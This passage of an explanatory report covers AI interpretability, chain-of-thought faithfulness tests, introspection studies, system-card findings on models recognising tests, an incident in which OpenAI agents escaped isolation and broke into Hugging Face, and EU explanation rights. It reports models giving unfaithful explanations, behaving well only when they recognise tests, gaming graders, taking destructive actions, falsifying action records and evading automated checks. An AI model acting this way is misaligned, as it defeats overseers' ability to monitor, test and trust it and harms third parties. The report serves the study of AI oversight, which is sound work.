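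Some findings also fail to carry over to new material. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, describes a 2021 study in which a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on another set of sentences. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, the parts of the model they had identified explained its behaviour less well.

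### The dispute over the whole approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott think such failures are to be expected. They compare large networks to the weather, which also has countless weakly interacting parts and which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can take in is perhaps a kilobyte long, a billion times shorter. If a text that short captured what the model does, nobody would need the model. A summary can still describe typical behaviour, but it leaves out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Instead of tracing circuits, they would rather study patterns across many neurons and adjust them directly, for example to make a model more honest. Hendrycks himself does this kind of research.

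Their argument is strong against the hope of explaining a model completely, but weaker against the hope of answering particular questions about it. One sentence can say that a model went from Dallas to Austin through Texas, for example, without explaining the rest of the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat explanation as a kind of compression, but they are more hopeful, because a network that copes with new inputs must have learned some regularities, which can be stated briefly. Both sides may be right if short explanations exist for a model's general methods but not for its exceptions. That would still leave the objection about rare, dangerous cases unanswered.

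The two approaches have also become harder to tell apart. The Jacobian lens reads patterns across many neurons and does not trace circuits, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended. Lindsey and colleagues had expected better methods to replace their own.

Potts (2025) gives the best defence of the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, while granting its main weakness. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, since people built them and they are closed and deterministic, and that complexity hasn't stopped biologists. He also lists cases in which understanding a network led to a better one. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat its rivals. However, some of his other examples come from free-form study of how networks behave, which critics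 of circuit tracing don't object to.

Potts acknowledged in August 2025 that he could not point to a success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering earlier that year, people noticed from its behaviour, and no study of its internals is publicly known to have helped diagnose or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise. The honesty experiment by Gurnee and colleagues came a year later and is closer to the success he wanted, but it is a laboratory result from two tests of one small model.

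Amodei is far more optimistic. In April 2025 he predicted that researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. Later evidence supports him in some respects. Interventions have worked on commercial models, and teams have found planted objectives. Analysis has also become faster, because the Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, while a circuit graph takes a researcher hours.

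The evidence for reliability is much weaker. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find it with probability *d*. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the objective is there after all is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d) + 0.9}$$

A clean audit lowers the risk from 10 per cent to only 7.7 per cent if the detection rate *d* is 25 per cent, and to about 0.6 per cent if *d* is 95 per cent. No one knows *d* for any current method. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that finding nothing with their tools would be only very modest evidence of safety, and Gurnee and colleagues were similarly cautious fifteen months later.

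In June 2026 Horvitz and West warned that understanding of AI is falling behind the technology itself. The dates of the main experiments fit their view. Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after the model's release, and most of the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues concern a model released about nine months before their publication. Researchers may be even further behind in the amount of work they can explain, because models now carry out long tasks by themselves and a circuit graph covers one piece of text. Researchers could therefore know much more than they did in 2025 and still understand a smaller share of what the newest models do. The warning is hard to test, though, because there is no agreed measure of how much of a model people understand.

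### Questions researchers can and cannot answer

The answers below assume that researchers have full access to a model's weights.

| Question about a model | Can researchers answer it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Does its activity contain information about a concept that they can illustrate with examples? | Usually, with a probe |
| Does a particular feature affect a particular answer? | Usually, by changing the feature and running the model again |
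| Did it go through an intermediate step, such as Texas, to reach a short answer? | Partly: circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts on one model |
| Has it registered that it is in a test? | Partly: words such as "fake" sometimes appear in the lens, but their absence proves little |
| Does it have a hidden objective? | Partly: auditors have found planted ones, often with help from the training data |
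| Does an explanation include everything that mattered to the answer? | No |
| Is it free of hidden objectives? | No |
| How will it behave in situations unlike any that people have tested? | No |

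## Tests of whether models explain themselves accurately

Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot can examine its weights, so someone who wants to know why it gave an answer asks it. The explanation it writes is probably the kind people see most often, and it is much easier to read than a saliency map or a circuit graph. But a language model produces this explanation the way it produces all its text, by computing which words are likely to come next, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer.

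### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Circuit tracing, the method that found the route from Dallas to Austin, showed two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the method that schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

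Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such a guide. Developers would also find the mismatch hard to train away, because they can mark an explanation as unfaithful only if they already know how the model computed the answer.

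The false account of the sum is harmless, but others can hide a bad reason. In another test, the researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five, and told it that the user had got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had got this figure by dividing the user's answer by five. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written calculation changed to match.

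### Hints in the question

Circuit tracing is too slow to check thousands of explanations, so most tests use a method that doesn't require looking inside the model. Researchers ask a question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

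Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models' answers shifted while their step-by-step explanations never mentioned the cause. Those models are long out of date. Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which write out their working at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer.

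Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Some appealed to an expert's opinion or to an answer the model had supposedly given before. Others exposed the answer key, for example in the question's metadata. The researchers then calculated

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

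Young reports that the rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a chain's length and apparent care were not evidence that it was complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. He measured faithfulness in two ways. In one, another AI model judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three AI models voted on the chains without a match. These are some of the rates:

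| Model | 2025 test | 2026 test, single AI judge | 2026 test, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 75% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | not tested | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | not tested | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | not tested | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | not tested | 68% | 99% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | not tested | 40% | 37% |

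DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate rose from 39 per cent in one test to 75 per cent in Young's, though both were meant to measure the same thing. Young thinks that his hints were more explicit, that his judge applied a broader standard, and that the model may have changed between the tests. The choice of judge also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the twelve models under a single judge but first under the combination of keywords and a panel. A published faithfulness rate therefore means little without the exact hint and counting rule.

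The gap was largest for hints that cited a professor. The single judge found that 54 per cent of chains acknowledged these hints, while the keywords and panel put the figure at 97 per cent. A chain that mentions the professor and then gives other grounds for the answer would pass a keyword search but could fail with the judge. The keyword search could be enough for an auditor who only wants a warning that something may have swayed the model, but not for someone who wants the real reason for the answer.

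Models acknowledged a hint about their own supposed earlier answer least often, in 36 per cent of cases, and one about a stolen answer key most often, in 79 per cent. The stolen key also changed far more answers, which raises the overall average to 70 per cent. If the five kinds of hint that the judge assessed counted equally, the average would be 63 per cent. The lower figures are more relevant to ordinary users, because people often tell a chatbot what an expert thinks or what it said earlier, and seldom give it a stolen answer key.

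### What a hint test can miss

Some switches to the hinted answer may have nothing to do with the hint. A model that is close to guessing may change its answer whenever the wording changes, and sometimes it will choose the hinted option by chance. If one switch in ten happened this way, a model that acknowledged every hint it used would still score only 90 per cent.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can omit a hint without being unfaithful. Suppose the hint is that a professor favors option C, and it leads the model to examine C more closely and find a sound argument that settles the matter. The chain would omit what prompted the model to look for the argument but still give the reasoning that produced the answer.

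*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that such tests plant one known cue and measure one behaviour, so they can't find influences that nobody planted. Other methods can find these influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on naturally worded questions without a planted cue. A model might answer "yes" both when asked if X is greater than Y and when asked if Y is greater than X, and argue plausibly for each answer. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and if the model does this consistently, a preference for "yes" may explain its answers better than either argument. Reasoning models still did this, but less than other models.

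All these rates concern the chain of thought, but a user may see only the final answer. Young searched both for keywords and found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore often find no mention of the hint. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the information. That may be too strong, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. It would help to know how often the final answers left out other reasons given in the chains.

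### Tasks that require written working

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a chain of thought can be valuable evidence even if it is incomplete. The paper's many authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their main argument depends on how language models are built. Within the computation of one piece of text, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The only way to get a result from a late layer back to an early one is to write it down and read it again. If a model has *L* layers and has written *n* pieces of text, the longest sequence of steps it can have carried out, one after another, is roughly

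$$L\,(n+1)$$

A model with 100 layers can do at most about 100 steps in a row before it writes anything. By the time it has written 50 pieces of text, it can do about 5,000. So on a hard enough task, some of the reasoning has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text because models learned to write from human language.

The argument suggests that hint tests are an unfavourable case, because a model can copy a hinted letter without any working and so does not need the chain of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) offers some support. It found that adding a cue to a question sharply reduced the number of written steps that affected the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared simple hints with hints that a model could use only after doing a calculation. It reports that,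 across eleven models, the reasoning could still be monitored when hiding the hint would have required computation.

Chains of thought have also exposed misbehaviour in practice. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so, and one that wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. Software that reads the chain can catch some cases that a check of the model's actions alone would miss. Such a monitor needs only a sign that something is wrong, which is a much lower standard than a full and faithful account of the computation.

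A chain of thought that reveals misconduct is better evidence than one that looks innocent, because a model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes that monitoring is reliable whenever a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task. Training can also weaken the link between text and behaviour. According to Young, when Chen and colleagues' models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

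Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. If developers reward written reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to produce it without changing what it does. Newer designs might also do long reasoning entirely in internal activity, leaving no text to read. They therefore want developers to test how well monitors can follow each model's reasoning, and to publish the results. The argument from architecture still holds for models of the current type, but it doesn't establish how hard a task has to be before a model must write out its working. That threshold should rise as models do more within their layers.

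### Placing a concept in a model's activity

A model could describe its own computation reliably only if information about its internal state reached the text it writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether this ever happens, in work that Anthropic first published in October 2025. He recorded a model's activity when he asked it about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern *v* that stood for the concept. He then added the pattern to the activity *h* at one layer during an unrelated conversation:

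$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here α sets the strength. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model said yes and named the concept, both before it had used the word elsewhere in its response. Otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In one failed trial, with the pattern for "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's commercial models claimed to detect one. Adding the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

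Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles a user asking a chatbot to explain itself. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it said it had meant to write the word. Its account evidently depended on its internal state, which is some evidence of introspection. But its claim that it had meant to write the word was false, because Lindsey had chosen it.

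Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. One of the models, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in 54 per cent of its usable answers at the best layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 14 per cent at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without having reliable access to what it is, and that it guesses a common word instead. The detection result also calls for caution, because at one strong setting the injected model said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

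Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such models detect interference with their activity at all. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual only in the trials with an injection, so a correct "yes" could mean that the model detected the injection or just that it detected something unusual. The researchers added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The researchers couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used, so the criticism may not apply to it. They also point out that a simple rule that printed a warning whenever activity exceeded a threshold could detect injections without any self-knowledge.

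Later studies haven't settled the matter. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where it locates the intervention. The paper favours the view that models process information about their own states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added a pain-associated pattern to a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and with training the model could name it without error. Without that training, the model's rate of reporting the pattern was hardly ever higher than in comparison trials. Information can therefore be present in a model and affect its behaviour without appearing in its account of itself.

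Some evidence points the other way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the results mixed overall, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The first model seems to have used information about itself that the second lacked. The experiment tested prediction, though, so it doesn't show that the model could explain why it behaved as it did.

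### What a user can infer

A chatbot's explanation, like the drawn routes in Vasconcelos's maze experiments, can help a user check the answer even if it isn't faithful. The school method of addition is a good reason to believe that 36 and 59 make 95, even though the model didn't use it. But an explanation that reads well is little evidence for the answer if nobody checks it.

The explanation deserves much less confidence as a report of what caused the answer. Suppose a user tells a chatbot what she thinks is wrong with her car, and such remarks sway 30 answers in 100. If the chatbot acknowledged this as rarely as the final answers did in Young's keyword count, it would do so in about 9 of those 30 answers. The other 21 would be among the 91 answers that don't mention her remark, so the chance that she swayed an answer falls only from 30 to 23 per cent when the chatbot doesn't mention it.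 Asking directly may not help, since *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint while using it. She would learn more by describing the symptoms without her theory in a new conversation, preferably several times, and comparing the answers.

An explanation that acknowledges an influence is probably more informative, but these tests can't show how much more. They covered only cases where the hint changed the answer, so they don't measure how often a model attributes its answer to a hint that made no difference.

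How much this matters depends on what the user needs. The car owner can have a mechanic check the diagnosis, and then it doesn't matter how the chatbot reached it. But if a language model refuses someone's loan application, she wants to know what counted against her so that she can correct a mistake or challenge the decision. A sensible argument for refusing her doesn't help her do that if the model refused her for another reason.

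## What interpretability added to safety reports and incident investigations

A developer about to release a model has the same reason as the loan applicant to doubt the model's explanations of its own behavior, but the developer also has the weights and can examine the model's internals. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in autumn 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report on tests and risks released with the model, includes results from mechanistic interpretability for the first time.

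### Good behaviour in a recognised test

Anthropic couldn't take Sonnet 4.5's good test results at face value because the model could suspect it was being tested, and ordinary tests could not solve this problem. When evaluators checked whether the model would flatter a user's political opinions, it replied that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer them to be honest about it (Fortune, 2025).

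Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests, and in real use, it misbehaves at a rate *m*. The tests will then show a rate of

$$(1-r)\,m$$

If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests but always behaves well in the tests it recognises, its true rate of misbehaviour depends on how many it recognised. The true rate is 2 per cent if it recognised half the tests, and 20 per cent if it recognised 95 per cent of them. Evaluators can count the tests in which the model writes that it is being tested, but it may recognise others without writing so.

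Anthropic's researchers therefore compared the model's internal features at different stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger. These features were also active when the model read invented emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed them. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they used both sparse autoencoder features and directions found by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. On alignment tests where it had not misbehaved before, it now did so roughly 8 per cent of the time.

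This is probably the clearest case of interpretability adding something to a safety assessment, because no behavioural test could have shown that the good results depended partly on those features. But 8 per cent isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. A feature for suspicious content may also help a model notice real fraud, so suppressing it could make the model behave worse than it normally would. The figure could also be too low, if the model recognised tests through other features that the researchers hadn't found.

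The commentator Zvi argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that test recognition was not the main reason for the model's better results. Zvi pointed out that the model had also improved in tests that gave it little context and closely resembled situations it could meet in real use, and concluded that it couldn't have known they were tests. This is a good argument if people can judge which situations a model can't tell apart. Judging this has become harder, because Anthropic reported in 2026 that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by the internal activity of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.

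The finding qualified Sonnet 4.5's test results, but Anthropic released the model anyway. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the model's written output was enough to change what Anthropic reported. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests, which tempted the model to commit blackmail and other crimes. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had often written that it recognised the tests, so the results were not a reliable guide to real behaviour.

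### What Anthropic found in later models

Anthropic soon made it a regular part of its assessments to suppress signs that a model recognised a test. It repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and also monitored that model's features for signs of deception by omission. When Anthropic suppressed the signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in any earlier model. The company called the result moderately concerning and released the model.

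For Claude Mythos Preview, also from April 2026, researchers estimated how often the model considered that it might be in a test but did not write this down. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the system card, puts this at about 29 per cent of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests. If the model behaved perfectly in all of those and as it would in real use in the rest, it would misbehave about 1.4 times as often in real use as the tests suggested. This correction is modest, but the 29 per cent includes only the cases that the method could detect.

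The summary also describes occasional cases in which Mythos Preview worked out internally how a program would grade it, and even how to disguise what it had done, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. These cases are still a strong argument for internal methods, because a monitor that read only the text would have missed them.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of breaking the rules as it did so. This affects the remedy, because a developer can teach a model not to delete someone's files if it hasn't learned that rule, but teaching it again may not help if the model already represents the action as forbidden.

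*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, suggests that such measurements still fall short. It argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests. It adds that the AI models that helped judge Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family, so they may share its blind spots. The critique claims only that Anthropic was more confident in some of its conclusions than the methods justified, not that the model is unsafe.

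### Explaining the attack on Hugging Face

An investigation after an accident tests interpretability differently, because investigators start with the bad behaviour and have to explain it. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the AI agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

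Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

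Records of the agents' actions were enough to establish what had happened and who was responsible. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events without knowing which model had caused them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the breach to its agents when it found stolen credentials among their files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

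OpenAI's figures also suggest what set the agents off. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Compared with the other 700, an unsolved task was therefore more likely to come up by a factor of

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The agents' written reasoning and messages explain why they attacked Hugging Face, which their actions alone don't. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those answers, so an agent could have got a perfect score just by submitting one. But the agents expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained by the wrong method,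 so they looked for ways to fool it.

Even with the agents' written reasoning, people disagreed about the motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI gave much the same explanation in its August report. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues add that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they did not have time to check the classifications closely.

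Some of the action records were false because the agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, always as an obvious small-scale test. In one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The agents tried hard to alter the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. If so, the incident supports Korbak and colleagues' warning against rewarding models for written reasoning that looks good.

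Neither explanation relied on the models' internal activity. OpenAI reviewed actions, outputs and written reasoning from millions of training and test runs, and its report names no interpretability method. Wijk and colleagues worked from the messages and transcripts. They couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so they couldn't have tried an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5.

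Internal evidence would probably have added little on some questions. Agents wrote openly that Hugging Face's systems were outside their task, and one decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Internal evidence would have been more useful for judging whether the agents meant to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about how to evade automatic checks, but only rare and weak signs that agents intended to hide from humans. Since Mythos Preview sometimes considered its grader without mentioning it in writing, the scarcity of these signs in the agents' text is only moderate evidence that they did not intend to hide from humans.

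OpenAI plans to prevent another attack through stronger security, further training, faster responses and much wider monitoring of written reasoning. It claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues' remit did not include checking OpenAI's claims.

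Better insight into the models might not have prevented the attack either. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff investigated and found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic uses interpretability mainly to check its behavioural tests, and OpenAI explained the attack without it. Behavioural tests are also easier for outsiders to check. Two outside research organisations helped test Sonnet 4.5, and anyone with access to a released model can give it similar tests. Repeating Anthropic's suppression experiment would require the model's weights, which Anthropic does not publish. Outsiders can still try the method on other models. Hua was working on a similar project with models that he and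 his colleagues had trained to behave differently in tests, so they knew what the method ought to find.

Outsiders who investigate an incident depend on the developer for evidence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two, they had transcripts of only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, which covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, they would have missed much of what they later reported, including the successful falsification of records.

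OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. They state that, except where noted otherwise, the removals did not matter to their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American authorities have after a plane crash.

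The volume of text was another obstacle. Written reasoning is easier to read than internal activity, but many transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes, including inventing differences between two sets of data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident they would have noticed.

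The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI examined this itself and reported that cheating had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

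Developers also choose which internal findings to publish. Suppose researchers suppress forty features that don't affect a model's honesty, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to by chance. On average, two will look important. A system card that described only those two would mislead readers even if every number in it were correct, so readers need to know how many features the researchers tested and how many showed no effect.

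It is also hard to tell whether interpretability changed anyone's judgment of a model, because the system cards include no assessment made without it for comparison. A developer could find out by having two teams assess the same model before release, giving only one team access to the model's internal activity, and recording each team's recommendation before they discussed their findings.

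## What laws and regulators require to be explained

Laws on AI require companies to explain their systems to several groups of people with different needs. Someone refused a loan needs reasons she can act on. The loan officer who uses the system needs to know what its score means and when to doubt it. A regulator needs documents on how the developer built and tested the model, and an auditor needs enough access to check them. A developer can write the documents and give the auditor access without knowing how its network reaches any particular answer. Explaining the decision to the person refused the loan is harder, and European judges have done the most to define what a company must tell her.

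### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

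The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give her own view and ask for a human to step in. Under Article 15 she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this phrase creates a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble, which isn't binding. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the phrase does create such a right.

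The duty can fall on a credit bureau as well as on the company that rejects the customer. In a 2023 case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court had held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Under the 2025 ruling, the company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A printout of every multiplication in a bank's neural network would therefore not meet the legal requirement, for much the same reason that it doesn't work as an explanation. A system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile, the judges suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter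 and colleagues proposed in 2017.

An explanation must be faithful to the procedure actually applied and short enough for a customer to follow. SCHUFA's points table meets both requirements, but a large neural network is hard to explain both accurately and concisely. As Rudin pointed out, a short summary of such a network will be wrong in some cases. A counterfactual avoids this problem by stating one true fact about the model instead of summarising all of it. But it leaves out most of the procedure, and the judges said only that a national court could find it sufficient. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice added that the person must be able to understand how the company used her data, as well as which data it used, and a single counterfactual shows only part of that.

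An expert who advised the Vienna court had wanted the customer to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to see the scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's explanation. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria can't replace that case-by-case judgment with a provision that generally denies access when trade secrets are at stake.

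A customer may therefore receive an explanation that she can't verify but an official can. For neural networks, this check may be the more useful part of the ruling, because an official with access to the model could change the customer's data, run the model again and see whether the company's explanation is true.

### When a loan officer signs the decision

The GDPR's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply if a loan officer really considers the score and makes up her own mind. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers many of these cases. The European Commission's *Article 86*, an official copy of the current text, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, which the organisation using the system must provide. The right covers most of the high-risk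 uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*, an article by a seller of compliance services, includes recruitment and credit scoring among these uses.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) credits the consumer organisation and its members with successfully calling for this right. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may add little in practice to the one in the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

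Article 86 also seems to require less explanation of an opaque model than the Austrian ruling does. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because the network gave her a score of 412 and she has been in her job for only two months. The bank might name those two facts as the main elements of the decision without saying why the network produced 412. If judges accept that, the bank has to explain only what its officer did, which requires no interpretability.

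It is also unclear when people can first use the right. The Act's amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone Article 86, so the article should have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, and a bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the timetable, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this would let a bank install a credit model in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR's right doesn't depend on these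 dates.

### Operators, regulators and auditors

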